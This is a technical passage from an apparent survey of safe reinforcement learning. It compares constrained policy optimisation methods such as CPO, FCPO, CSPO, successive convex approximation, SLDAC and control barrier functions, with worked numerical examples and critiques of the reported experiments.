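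Such a penalty is exact, meaning free of bias, once $\kappa$ reaches the optimal Lagrange multiplier. In the earlier example, where each extra hazard step earns the robot one unit of return, that multiplier is 1. With $\kappa=0.5$, the robot still gains half a unit for every hazard step beyond the limit, so the penalty doesn't keep it within the limit. With $\kappa=50$, the solution is correct, but the penalty gradient is 50 times as strong as the reward gradient, and a small error in the predicted cost can switch it on or off.

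Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) adds a logarithmic barrier to PPO's objective. The barrier $\beta\log(d-J_C)$ acts as a penalty on $J_C$ whose weight is $\beta$ divided by the margin $d-J_C$. With $\beta=1$, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 10 hazard steps, 1 at a margin of 1, and 10 at a margin of 0.1. The weight therefore rises before any violation, which does not happen with P3O or the ordinary multiplier. However, the barrier is undefined once the policy is infeasible, and a fixed $\beta$ causes the bias that the C-TRPO paper criticised.

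### FCPO: a penalty inside a trust region

Sun and colleagues combine the exact penalty with a limit on the KL divergence. Their method, feasible constraint policy optimization (FCPO), solves

$$\max_{\pi,\,z}\;L_{\pi_k}(\pi)-\sigma\max(0,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z=e(\pi),\quad\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

where $e(\pi)=L^C_{\pi_k}(\pi)-d$ is the predicted excess and $\sigma$ is the penalty coefficient. (The paper uses a slack variable with the opposite sign to $z$.) The problem has a solution even if the current policy is far beyond the limit, so FCPO needs no recovery step.

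The separate variable $z$ makes the problem suitable for the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into easier parts, solves them in turn, and uses a multiplier to make their answers agree. Each round has three steps, with $\rho>0$ controlling how strongly the algorithm penalises disagreement:

1. Update the policy to raise the surrogate return while keeping $\tfrac\rho2\big(e(\pi)-z+\nu/\rho\big)^2$ small.
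2. Update $z$ to minimise $\sigma\max(0,z)+\tfrac\rho2\big(e(\pi)-z+\nu/\rho\big)^2$.
3. Update the multiplier to $\nu+\rho\,(e(\pi)-z)$.

In the first step, the price on cost is $\nu+\rho(e(\pi)-z)$, which splits into

$$\nu\;+\;\rho\,\big(e(\pi_k)-z\big)\;+\;\rho\,\big(e(\pi)-e(\pi_k)\big).$$

Sun and colleagues identify these as an integral, a proportional and a derivative term, so ADMM produces a PID controller without separate gains. The derivative term uses the change in cost that the surrogate predicts for the new policy, rather than the usual change between the last two batches, so it can counteract a rise before the robot runs that policy.

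The second and third steps simplify further. Solving for $z$ and substituting the result gives

$$\nu_{\text{new}}=\min\big(\sigma,\;\max(0,\;\nu+\rho\,e(\pi))\big).$$

This is the ordinary multiplier update with a cap of $\sigma$, applied to the predicted excess and repeated several times on each batch. The cap also explains why changing $\sigma$ from 5 to 40 made little difference in the experiments. Once $\sigma$ is above the multiplier the task needs, raising it further does not change the solution.

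By one theorem, for a large enough $\sigma$, violations never grow and the return never falls while the policy is feasible. The theorem applies to a version that includes the full bound on the surrogate's error and therefore takes very small steps. For the trust-region version, the violation is at most the excess CPO permits plus any predicted excess left in $z$. Neither result strictly applies to the implementation, which replaces exact minimisation with PPO's clipped objective and stops when the divergence exceeds its limit.

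### CSPO: a correction scaled by distance

The same multiplier $\nu$ can have very different effects depending on the length of the cost gradient $b$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ against the cost changes the linearised cost by $-\eta\nu\|b\|^2$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\nu=1$, the linearised cost falls by 0.01 where the gradient has length 1, which is too little, and by 1 where it has length 10, which may overshoot.

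Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, correct for this with constraint-sensitive policy optimization. They begin with the shortest parameter change that removes a violation $e$ according to the linearised cost:

$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{e}{\|b\|^2}\,b,\qquad\|\Delta\theta\|=\frac{e}{\|b\|}.$$

The length $e/\|b\|$ is an estimate of the signed distance to the safety boundary, positive on the infeasible side. CSPO adds $\tfrac\alpha2\max(0,e)^2/\|b\|^2$ to the loss of a Lagrangian method, which raises the price to

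$$\nu_{\text{eff}}=\nu+\frac{\alpha\max(0,e)}{\|b\|^2}.$$

The correction on its own now lowers the linearised cost by $\eta\alpha e$ in each step, however steep the cost is. In control terms, it is a proportional term that applies only above the limit, with a gain that adapts to the local gradient. It is also closely related to CPO's step back to the limit, $-(c/s)H^{-1}b$. CSPO replaces $H$ with the identity, which avoids the matrix solve but measures distance in parameters instead of behaviour. Belouadah and colleagues suggest a version that uses the Fisher matrix as future work.

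The parameter $\alpha$ is the fraction of the violation that the correction is meant to remove. The researchers used 0.85 for locomotion, where violations can be sudden and large, and 0.3 for navigation. They also propose setting $\alpha$ to the excess divided by the limit, capped at 1. With a limit of 25, $\alpha$ is 0.2 at a cost of 30 and 1 at a cost of 50 or more.

Because the correction and its gradient vanish for feasible policies, CSPO has the same KKT points as the original problem. Belouadah and colleagues criticise FOCOPS and CUP for lacking this property. The criticism seems wrong for FOCOPS when gradients are exact and no cap on the multiplier is active. If neither the policy nor the multiplier changes, then $g=\nu b$ and either the cost is at the limit or it is below the limit and the multiplier is zero, which are the KKT conditions.

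During training, CSPO guarantees only that, for small enough steps, the predicted violation falls whenever it exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\alpha$. Below that threshold, the reward gradient can still push the cost up until the ordinary multiplier grows large enough to offset it. The threshold also depends on the gradients' sizes, so it is not a cap on the true cost.

The researchers measured how long policies took to become feasible again after a violation. In the humanoid task, recovery took an average of 2.3 training epochs where the cost gradient was small and 6.2 where it was large. They interpret the slower recovery as deliberate caution in steep regions. But violations may also be larger there, and the comparison does not control for their size.

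### What the exact solve still provides

Supporters of trust regions can reply that the computational savings are modest. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, CPO took 22–32% longer than the alternatives. The extra time matters when a fast simulator supplies the data and researchers train many policies, but it matters much less for a physical robot, where collecting 20 more episodes may take hours and a constraint violation may cause damage.

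CPO gives control over individual updates because it computes a new multiplier at every step, so the multiplier does not lag behind the policy. PCPO keeps this control, and FCPO recovers some of it by updating the multiplier within each batch.

| Method | How it sets the price of cost | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Solves for it at each update | Excess at most the surrogate's error |
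| PCPO | Projection at each update | Same as CPO from a feasible policy; weaker from an infeasible one |
| FOCOPS | Ordinary multiplier update with a cap | CPO's bound, for the ideal policy only |
| CUP | Multiplier for an approximate projection | A bound that grows with the number of states |
| PPO- or TRPO-Lagrangian, with or without PID | Past excesses; PID adds the current excess and its change | No limit on the cost of an individual update |
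| P3O | Fixed coefficient above the limit | Same optimum as the hard constraint if the coefficient is large enough |
| IPO | Inversely proportional to the margin | Exact barrier keeps policies feasible, but biases the optimum |
| FCPO | Repeated capped updates on the predicted excess | CPO's bound plus any remaining predicted excess, for an exact solution |
| CSPO | Multiplier plus a correction scaled by the cost gradient | Same KKT points; large predicted violations shrink under small steps |

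CPO's bound is too loose to certify a robot at ordinary settings, so methods that use less computation do not give up a useful numerical guarantee. In practice, they lose the check in CPO's line search, which rejects any step whose surrogate cost is too high. FOCOPS, FCPO and CSPO instead stop an update according to the KL divergence alone. A first-order method could add the missing check with little extra computation by evaluating the surrogate cost on the existing batch after each round of gradient steps, and returning to the last acceptable policy if the predicted cost exceeds the limit. This would not correct the surrogate's errors, but it would stop an outdated multiplier from allowing an update already predicted to be unsafe.

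## Successive convex approximation of the policy problem

The guarantees for CPO and its relatives bound how far a single update can exceed the cost limit, but they don't show that training ends at a good feasible policy. Gu and colleagues note that CPO still lacks a theory of the difference between its non-convex problem and the convex approximation it solves. Successive convex approximation (SCA) uses surrogates whose values and gradients at the current policy approach those of the true return and cost as the iterations go on. This makes it possible to prove convergence to a KKT point of the original constrained problem.

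The method comes from signal processing. *Stochastic Successive Convex Approximation for Non-Convex Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (Liu, Lau and Kananian, 2018) develops it for problems whose objective and constraints are expectations that the optimiser can only estimate from samples. In one example, a base station minimises its transmission power while giving each user a required average data rate, without exact knowledge of the radio channels.

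An older approach, majorisation-minimisation, requires every surrogate to be an upper bound on the true function. Because the surrogates overestimate the cost, every point is feasible if the first one is. SCA requires the surrogate to be convex but not an upper bound, which leaves more freedom to choose an accurate one. Liu and colleagues point out that noise breaks the feasibility guarantee of majorisation-minimisation anyway, because the surrogates then depend on random samples.

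### One iteration of SCA

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) adapted SCA to CMDPs in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. SCA works on the constrained problem directly. They object that a primal-dual method must solve a new reinforcement-learning problem for each value of the multiplier, and that its theory depends on solving those problems optimally.

At iteration $k$, the agent runs the current policy and estimates its return $\hat J_k$, its cost $\hat C_k$ and their gradients $g_k$ and $b_k$. One episode is enough, though averaging several gives steadier estimates. The surrogates, with signs arranged for maximising return, are

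$$\tilde J_k(\theta)=\hat J_k+g_k^\top(\theta-\theta_k)-\tau\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2,\qquad \tilde C_k(\theta)=\hat C_k+b_k^\top(\theta-\theta_k)+\tau\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2.$$

Each is a tangent plus a quadratic term, with a fixed $\tau>0$, that makes large moves look worse. The algorithm adds them to running averages,

$$\bar J_k=(1-\rho_k)\,\bar J_{k-1}+\rho_k\tilde J_k,\qquad \bar C_k=(1-\rho_k)\,\bar C_{k-1}+\rho_k\tilde C_k,$$

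and solves the convex subproblem

$$\bar\theta_k=\arg\max_\theta\;\bar J_k(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\bar C_k(\theta)\le d.$$

If no $\theta$ satisfies the constraint, the algorithm relaxes the limit by the smallest possible amount. It minimises $\alpha$ subject to $\bar C_k(\theta)\le d+\alpha$, which has a closed-form solution. In either case the policy moves only part of the way to the solution:

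$$\theta_{k+1}=(1-\eta_k)\,\theta_k+\eta_k\bar\theta_k.$$

The two-junction example shows what $\tau$ and $\eta_k$ do. Suppose the robot takes the short way with probability $p$ at both junctions, so that the cost is $p^2$, and let the return be $p$. With $\tau=1$, the surrogate equals the cost, because $p^2$ has a second derivative of 2. With $\tau=0.1$, the surrogate underestimates the cost of large moves. If the policy starts at $p=0.1$ and the cost limit is 0.1, the subproblem's solution is $p=0.48$, where the true cost is 0.23. Damping with $\eta_k=0.1$ limits the step, much as the trust region does in CPO, so the policy moves only to $p=0.14$, where the true cost is 0.02. The next iteration builds a new surrogate at that point.

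A large $\tau$ can make the subproblem infeasible. At $p=0.9$ with $\tau=4$, the surrogate cost is at least 0.61, so the algorithm relaxes the limit by 0.51 and moves toward $p=0.675$. With $\tau=0.1$, the subproblem at the same point is feasible.

Tasks without a fixed end require estimating a discounted total from a finite episode. Yu and colleagues stop the episode after each step with probability $1-\gamma$ and add up the undiscounted costs. The agent reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected sum equals the expected discounted total. They also multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$, which would make the constraint 100 times too loose at $\gamma=0.99$ unless the limit is rescaled by the same factor.

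### Averaging instead of large batches

CPO estimates the cost from a fresh batch at every update, whereas SCA uses a running average over many iterations. Yu and colleagues used $\rho_k=\tfrac23k^{-2/3}$ and $\eta_k=\tfrac23k^{-3/4}$ in their experiment. At iteration 1,000, $\rho_k$ is 0.0067, so the running average has about as much noise as the mean of 300 episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, its standard error is 1.7, even though the agent runs only one episode per iteration.

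The old episodes come from old policies, so the average is useful only if the policy has barely changed since. The theory therefore requires $\eta_k/\rho_k$ to go to zero, so the policy must eventually update much more slowly than the average does. Under the schedule above, this ratio is $k^{-1/12}$. It is still 0.56 at iteration 1,000 and would reach 0.1 only after a trillion iterations, so a real run never gets near the limit in which the condition holds.

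Small steps also make constraint violations slow to correct. If the subproblem is feasible, convexity guarantees that each update removes at least a fraction $\eta_k$ of the surrogate's excess over the limit. At iteration 1,000 that fraction is 0.4%, so halving a violation could take up to about 200 updates.

At the start of training, the running averages underestimate the cost because they begin at zero and $\rho_1$ is 2/3. A measured cost of 30 enters the first subproblem as 20, which looks feasible under a limit of 25. Setting $\rho_1=1$ would avoid this.

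### The convergence theorem

The theorem of Yu and colleagues assumes that the policy parameters stay in a bounded, closed set and that four other conditions hold:

- **Step sizes.** The sums of $\rho_k$ and $\eta_k$ are infinite, the sums of their squares are finite, $\eta_k$ decreases from a small enough initial value, and $\eta_k/\rho_k\to0$.
- **Smoothness.** The sampled return and cost are continuously differentiable in $\theta$, and neither they nor their derivatives change faster than a fixed rate.
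- **Starting point.** The first policy is feasible, or else every stationary point of the problem of minimising cost alone is feasible.
- **Slater's condition.** Some $\theta$ has a cost strictly below the limit according to the surrogate that the averages converge to.

If a subsequence of the policies then converges, its limit is, with probability one, a stationary point of the original problem.

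The proof first shows that the running averages approach the surrogate that exact expectations would give at the current policy. The policies therefore approach the feasible set, and a limit point $\tilde\theta$ solves the limiting subproblem built around it. The quadratic terms have zero gradient at $\tilde\theta$, so the first-order conditions of that subproblem are the KKT conditions of the original problem.

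Slater's condition is mild for an ordinary cost limit $d$. It holds if the limiting policy's cost is below $d$. It also holds if the cost equals $d$, its gradient is nonzero and the parameters are in the interior of their set, because a small step against the gradient then lowers the cost. The condition fails when $d = 0$ and costs are never negative, as does C-TRPO's requirement of a positive margin. SCA's theory therefore excludes the setting for which Kanwar and colleagues designed SB-TRPO.

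The condition on infeasible starts is harder to check. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left, where even the best path spends 30 steps in a hazard. Passing on the right would avoid the hazard, but every path in between goes through it. If the limit is 25 steps, the robot can get stuck at 30, because any small change raises the cost. CPO's recovery steps follow the cost gradient and can get stuck there too. Yu and colleagues suggest running several initial policies and continuing from any feasible point one of them reaches.

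They also state that their algorithm does not guarantee safe exploration during training. The theorem guarantees safety only in the first of the four senses listed at the start, which requires only the final policy to meet the limit. It also gives no convergence rate, so it does not bound the cost regret.

Later work on SCA does provide rates. In *Constrained Stochastic Recursive Momentum Successive Convex Approximation*, Idrees, Arora and Rajawat (2024) track the objective's gradient with a recursive rule that reduces variance. They prove that the number of gradient samples needed is near-optimal with adaptive step sizes and optimal with non-adaptive ones, matching the best methods for unconstrained problems. Their main example is planning a trajectory around obstacles. Solving a CMDP also requires estimating the cost constraint from data generated by a changing policy, so the result does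 not transfer directly.

### The linear-quadratic experiment

Yu and colleagues tested their method on a constrained linear-quadratic regulator. The state $x_t$ has 15 components and the control $u_t$ has 8. The system follows $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$, and the policy is $u_t=-Fx_t$, where $F$ is a matrix of 120 parameters. The task is to minimise one quadratic function of states and controls while keeping another under a limit. Both functions are non-convex in $F$. With the constraint, the best controller may no longer be linear, so they searched for the best linear one.

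The entries of $A$ and $B$ and the initial state were random. The researchers chose the limit so that the unconstrained optimum violated it, and they started from $F=0$, which also violated it. In the run they plot, the policy became feasible after about 100 iterations.

Over 50 replicates, SCA needed an average of 604 policy updates to come within 0.02% of the minimum, with a standard deviation of 722. A Lagrangian method that alternates gradient steps on $F$ and the multiplier needed an average of 5,464, with a standard deviation of 2,116. Both reached almost the same objective value, 30.694 for SCA and 30.699 for the Lagrangian method. The ninefold difference in updates is far larger than sampling error could explain. However, SCA's standard deviation exceeds its mean, so some runs must have been much slower than average.

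The test provides little evidence about learning by trial and error. The gradients came from formulas that use the known matrices $A$ and $B$, so the only randomness was in the initial state, and the policy had no neural network. The comparison also counts updates rather than computing time, and each SCA update solves an optimisation problem, whereas each Lagrangian update takes a gradient step. The baselines did not include CPO.

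### Learning from old data

In *Successive Convex Approximation Based Off-Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) extended SCA to systems that run continuously and cannot restart an episode on demand, such as a base station. Their method, SCAOPO, constrains the long-run average cost per step. It can update the policy after every new action because it stores and reuses the latest $2T$ steps.

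For each of the older $T$ steps in the store, SCAOPO takes the costs of the $T$ steps starting there, subtracts the running average from each cost, and sums the results. This sum estimates the action's long-term effect and gives a sample of the gradient. When there are several costs and the subproblem is infeasible, the update minimises the largest constraint violation.

SCAOPO reuses old actions without reweighting them by their probability under the current policy, so its estimates are biased. Tian and colleagues prove that the bias vanishes as the policy changes more slowly, and that every limit point is a KKT point with probability one if the initial policy is feasible. They also assume that the effect of the system's initial state decays exponentially under any policy.

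SCAOPO estimates long-term effects from raw totals, which are noisy. *Single-Loop Deep Actor-Critic for Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Liu and Lin, 2023) replaces these totals with neural networks called critics. A conventional actor-critic method trains its critics almost to convergence before each policy update. The paper's method, SLDAC, updates its critics once or a few times per iteration and uses a second, slowly changing copy of each critic to compute the gradients.

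SLDAC's guarantee holds up to an error of order $m^{-1/6}\sqrt{\log m}$, where $m$ is the width of the critics, and the limiting policy may exceed the cost limit by this much. The error shrinks slowly, since halving the factor $m^{-1/6}$ requires critics 64 times as wide. At the width of 128 used in the experiments, the expression is about 1 before multiplication by an unknown constant, so the bound has no useful numerical value there. From an infeasible start, SLDAC converges either to an approximate KKT point or to an infeasible stationary point of the largest violation, like the robot stuck on the left of the obstacle.

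The original method of Yu and colleagues averages whole surrogate functions, so each old measurement comes with a gradient that corrects for how far the policy has moved since. SCAOPO and SLDAC instead average the measured costs and the gradients separately, so old costs are not corrected. In SLDAC's navigation experiment, a new cost estimate has a weight of about 0.08 at iteration 100. If the true cost is then rising by half a hazard step per update, the running average is about 6 hazard steps too low. This lag is much like that of a Lagrange multiplier, but it affects the cost estimate rather than the weight on the cost.

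### SLDAC against CPO

Wang and colleagues compared SLDAC with SCAOPO, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on three tasks, averaging over ten random seeds.

In the first task, a base station with eight antennas serves four users and minimises its power subject to a limit on each user's average delay. With or without stored data, SLDAC met the delay limits and used much less power than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. SCAOPO did about as well as SLDAC or worse, although it received 500 new observations per iteration compared with SLDAC's 100. Five critic updates per iteration worked almost as well as ten.

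The second task comes from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot environments. A car pushes a box to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for entering a hazard and 10 for touching a pillar. The cost limit is 0.025 per step, or 25 over 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues report that CPO failed because of large approximation errors and that PPO-Lagrangian met the limit but earned a low reward. SCAOPO's average reward was negative, which they attribute to its noisy totals. SLDAC earned the highest reward within the limit. Results were similar on the third task, a linear-quadratic regulator with 15 state components and 4 controls.

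Wang and colleagues credit SLDAC's better results in the first two tasks to its guaranteed convergence to a KKT point. The experiments don't support this explanation, because they don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theory requires very small steps. One of its suggested schedules moves the policy by a fraction $t^{-0.96}$ of the way to the subproblem's solution, while the power-control experiment used $t^{-0.7}$, which is six times larger at iteration 1,000. The experiments also kept the stores of old data at a fixed size instead of growing them with the logarithm of $t$. SCAOPO also has a KKT guarantee, but it did badly in the car task. Better critics and the reuse of data are more likely causes of SLDAC's advantage. The researchers also tuned SLDAC's step sizes for each task and do not report comparable tuning for CPO.

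### An SCA step beside a CPO step

If the estimates are exact and there is no earlier history, the solution of SCA's subproblem with one active cost is a step

$$x=\frac{g-\nu b}{2\tau(1+\nu)}.$$

This is the familiar combination of the two gradients, but without the inverse Fisher matrix. The table shows the results for the two-parameter example from CPO, with $g=(1,1)$, $b=(1,0)$, and $c$ again equal to the current cost minus the limit. Setting $\tau=3.54$ makes SCA's unconstrained step 0.2 long, the same as the radius of CPO's trust region.

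| $c$ | CPO step | SCA's solution before damping | Linearised cost minus limit at SCA's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | (0.141, 0.141) | (0.141, 0.141) | −0.159 |
| −0.05 | (0.050, 0.194) | (0.024, 0.083) | −0.026 |
| +0.10 | (−0.100, 0.173) | (−0.141, 0) | −0.041 |
| +0.30 | (−0.200, 0) | (−0.141, 0) | +0.159 |

At $c=-0.05$, CPO goes up to the linearised limit, while SCA stops about halfway because the quadratic term adds to the predicted cost. At $c=+0.10$, CPO can still repair the violation and gain reward in the same step. SCA's subproblem is already infeasible, so its solution only lowers the cost, and SCA then moves only a fraction $\eta_k$ of the way to that solution. With $\eta_k=0.1$, it changes the first parameter by −0.014, compared with −0.1 for CPO.

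The two methods differ in five respects:

| | CPO | SCA |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | KL divergence, through the Fisher matrix | Euclidean distance between parameters |
| Data | A fresh batch for each update | Running averages; SCAOPO and SLDAC also reuse stored data |
| Infeasible subproblem | Recovery step to the edge of the trust region | Smallest relaxation of the limit, then damping |
| Step control | Fixed trust region and a line search | Quadratic term and decreasing $\eta_k$, with no line search |
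| Guarantee | At every update, excess cost at most the surrogate's error | A KKT point in the limit, with no bound along the way |

The metric affects the iterates of SCA but not the set of policies at which it can stop. The quadratic terms vanish once the policy stops changing, so the KKT conditions there are the same under any metric.

Step control matters more near the optimum. CPO's formula scales every reward-seeking step to reach the edge of the trust region, however small the remaining gradient is. Unless the line search shortens the steps or the designer shrinks $\delta$, the policy keeps moving around the optimum instead of settling there. SCA's step shrinks with $g-\nu b$, and $\eta_k$ shrinks it further. The smaller steps let SCA converge, but they also slow its response to a new danger late in training.

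Tian and colleagues criticise CPO-based methods for being unable to guarantee a strictly feasible result in theory. This criticism is fair for the final policy, but SCA's policies can violate the limit at any finite iteration, and no theorem bounds the size of the violation. CPO's bound is very loose at ordinary settings, but it applies to the policy that the robot runs next.

### Keeping the product of decisions

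Both CPO and SCA rely on gradients that account for one changed decision at a time. Deshmukh and colleagues keep the combined effect of several decisions in *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (CCRL). Their variable is the log ratio $y(s,a)=\log\big(\pi(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)\big)$ between the new policy and the current one. The exact change in return over an episode is then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_k)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,e^{\,y(s_0,a_0)+\dots+y(s_t,a_t)}\,A^{\pi_k}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

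The product of probability ratios is the exponential of a sum of log ratios, which is convex in the log ratios. Terms with positive advantages therefore add up to a convex function $J^+$, and terms with negative advantages add up to $-J^-$, where $J^-$ is also convex. To maximise $J^+-J^-$, SCP replaces $J^+$ with its tangent and keeps $J^-$. Since a convex function never falls below its tangent, the true improvement is at least as large as the predicted one. A designer can keep only the last $h$ log ratios in each exponent, which reduces variance but introduces bias. With $h=1$, the objective is TRPO's surrogate.

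The new probabilities must also add up to 1 in every state. Standard SCP splits this equation into two inequalities and linearises one of them, but then the current policy is the only point that satisfies both. With two equally likely actions, for instance, the log ratios $(0.2,-0.2)$ satisfy the linearised condition but give probabilities that add up to 1.02. CCRL allows such a step and then divides the probabilities by 1.02, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. An extra penalty on the length of the step keeps this correction from cancelling the improvement.

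Deshmukh and colleagues prove two theorems for policies stored as tables:

1. Within one policy update, every round of SCP improves the objective, and the smallest squared step among the first $R$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $R$. Limit points are stationary if the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent.
2. Across updates, with $h$ covering the whole episode, the gap to the best return shrinks geometrically until it reaches a fixed neighbourhood of zero. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how close each inner solution comes to the global optimum.

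The second theorem requires near-global solutions, which the first does not guarantee, and finding a global optimum of a difference of convex functions is NP-hard in general. Neither theorem covers the practical version, which clips the log ratios, normalises the probabilities only after the last round, and fits a network to the result.

The experiments suggest that longer windows help when a reward depends on several coordinated decisions. In a small corridor task, the best first action brings an immediate loss and a large later reward. CCRL with $h=2$ reached 90% of the optimal return after 1.4 updates on average, compared with 3.1 for TRPO and 3.3 for PPO. In a longer, six-stage chain, CCRL with $h=6$ took 1.3 updates and PPO took 9.4. But CCRL with $h=1$ took only 1.6, so most of the advantage over PPO must come from something other than the longer window.

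On four standard control tasks, CCRL with $h=1$ matched PPO on two and trailed slightly on the others, and longer windows brought no consistent gain. In a simulated sepsis treatment with 20 decisions, both methods ended with about 82% survival, but CCRL averaged 81.5% over training, compared with 73.2% for PPO. CCRL needed tight clipping of the log ratios to achieve this. With a loose clip and $h=3$, its final survival fell to 11%.

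None of these experiments includes a cost limit or any other safety constraint. A cost limit would fit the method well if costs are never negative, because the exact expected cost is then a sum of exponentials with non-negative weights, which is convex in the log ratios and needs no linearisation. CCRL's normalisation only lowers the log ratios, so it could not push the cost back over the limit.

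In the two-junction example, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 gave a surrogate cost of 0.09 and a true cost of 0.25. The log-ratio formula gives exactly 0.25, but this value is hard to estimate from samples because only one episode in a hundred reaches the hazard under the old policy, and each of those gets a weight of 25. With a batch of 100 episodes, the standard error is also 0.25. In 37% of such batches, no episode reaches the hazard, so the estimated cost of every new policy is zero.

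## Sequential convex programming over planned actions

A robot with a model of its own dynamics can predict where a sequence of actions leads before it moves. It can therefore optimise over the next $N$ actions and the resulting states, instead of the weights of a policy network. In model predictive control (MPC), the robot solves this optimisation problem, carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again. The problem is usually non-convex because the dynamics are nonlinear and the free space around obstacles is not a convex set, so SCP is a natural way to solve it.

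### Successive convexification

Mao, Szmuk and Açıkmeşe deal with the nonlinear dynamics in *Successive Convexification of Non-Convex Optimal Control Problems and Its Convergence Properties*, and assume that the constraints on states and actions are already convex. Let the dynamics be $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$ and let $(\bar x,\bar u)$ be the current trajectory. In discrete time, their algorithm, SCvx, replaces the dynamics with

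$$x_{k+1}=f(\bar x_k,\bar u_k)+A_k(x_k-\bar x_k)+B_k(u_k-\bar u_k)+v_k,$$

where $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the derivatives of $f$ at the current trajectory and $v_k$ is the virtual control, which the objective penalises heavily.

Suppose a 1 kg mass moves at speed $v$ with thrust $u$ and drag $0.25v^2$. With one-second time steps, its speed is updated by $v_{k+1}=v_k+u_k-0.25v_k^2$. Linearising this equation at $v=1$ gives an error of $0.25(v-1)^2$, which is 0.01 at a speed of 1.2 but 0.25 at a speed of 2. To keep this error small, SCvx limits how far the planned actions may change in each iteration.

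As in Boyd's version of SCP, the algorithm accepts or rejects a step based on the ratio of actual to predicted improvement. In a simulated example, Mao and colleagues reject a step if it makes the objective worse, halve the trust region if the ratio is below 0.25, and double it if the ratio is at least 0.9. Ten accepted steps were enough to solve the example.

By the convergence theorem, every limit point is a stationary point of the penalised problem. Near a non-stationary point, shrinking the trust region reduces the linearisation error faster than the predicted improvement, so SCvx eventually accepts a step. Each accepted step there improves the objective by at least a fixed amount, which can happen only finitely many times because the objective is bounded.

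If the limit uses no virtual control, it also satisfies the first-order conditions of the original problem; otherwise, no real vehicle can follow the trajectory. *Successive Convexification with Feasibility Guarantee via Augmented Lagrangian* (2023) changes the penalty and claims convergence to a feasible local optimum. The 2018 paper *Successive Convexification* also claimed that the whole sequence of trajectories converges to a single limit. *Remarks on "Successive Convexification"* (2024) found errors in that proof and re-established the result only under stronger assumptions.

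### Control barrier functions

A planner could require every planned state to lie outside the hazards. A control barrier function also limits how fast the robot may approach them. Let $h(x)$ be positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call $h$ a control barrier function if at every state some permitted action satisfies

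$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. On the boundary, $h$ cannot fall. If the gradient of $h$ is nonzero there and a sufficiently regular controller always chooses such an action, a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it. If a disturbance pushes the robot out, the same condition drives it back.

Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, impose a discrete version at every step of the planning horizon:

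$$h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

Suppose $h$ is the distance to the nearest hazard and the scalar $\alpha$ is 0.05. A robot 1 m away may come at most 5 cm closer in the next step, and after ten steps it must still be at least 0.60 m away. With $\alpha=1$, the condition only requires the next state to be safe. Zeng and colleagues point out that a plain distance constraint of that kind doesn't affect the plan until an obstacle is within reach.

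A small $\alpha$ makes the robot react earlier, but it can leave the planner without a feasible action. For example, a robot 0.5 m from a hazard might move 0.1 m closer even under full braking. With $\alpha=0.05$, the condition allows only 0.025 m, so no action satisfies it, although the robot may still be able to stop in time. *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021) lets the optimiser relax the rate to avoid this infeasibility.

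C-TRPO's barrier acts on the expected cost of a whole policy, whereas a control barrier function acts on each state. The latter is therefore meant to ensure safety in the strictest sense, that the robot never enters a hazard.

### A planner inside a learned world model

SCvx needs a model of the dynamics, which many robots lack. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) trains neural networks on logged data to serve as this model, then runs SCP on it. The robot collects no further data, and an episode ends at the first constraint violation.

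An encoder compresses each observation into a state $z$ of 32 numbers. Other networks predict the next state $f(z,u)$, the reward $r(z,u)$, the value $V(z)$ of what happens after the horizon, and the distance $g(z)$ to the nearest violation. The barrier is $h(z)=g(z)-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a safety buffer in metres. At every time step the planner solves

$$\max_{z,u}\;\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k r(z_k,u_k)+\gamma^N V(z_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_{k+1}=f(z_k,u_k),\quad h(z_{k+1})\ge0.95\,h(z_k),$$

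with limits on the actions and a very small penalty on their size.

An optimiser tends to find actions whose returns a learned model overestimates, and with a fixed dataset, no new data corrects the error. Younger therefore trains the value network only on actions in the dataset and gives more weight to the better ones.

Each SCP iteration linearises all four functions and solves a quadratic program. Slack variables keep the program feasible, with a penalty weight of 1,000 on violations of the dynamics and 100 on violations of the barrier. A quadratic penalty on the distance from the current plan replaces a fixed trust-region radius. The algorithm rejects the step and doubles this penalty if the ratio of actual to predicted improvement is below 0.25, and halves the penalty if the ratio exceeds 0.75. After an accepted step, it runs the new actions through the dynamics network, so the plan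 always obeys the learned dynamics exactly and only the barrier can remain violated.

SCP is a local method, so Younger starts it from a sampled plan. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) and the cross-entropy method (CEM) draw many action sequences, score them in the model, and move the sampling distribution towards the best ones. The combined planner, SCP+MPPI, runs a small MPPI search with six rounds of 512 sequences. It then starts SCP from MPPI's plan or from its own previous plan shifted by one step, whichever has the better penalised objective. Since SCP accepts only improvements, the final plan's penalised objective is never worse than that of MPPI's plan.

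### Limiting the linearisation error

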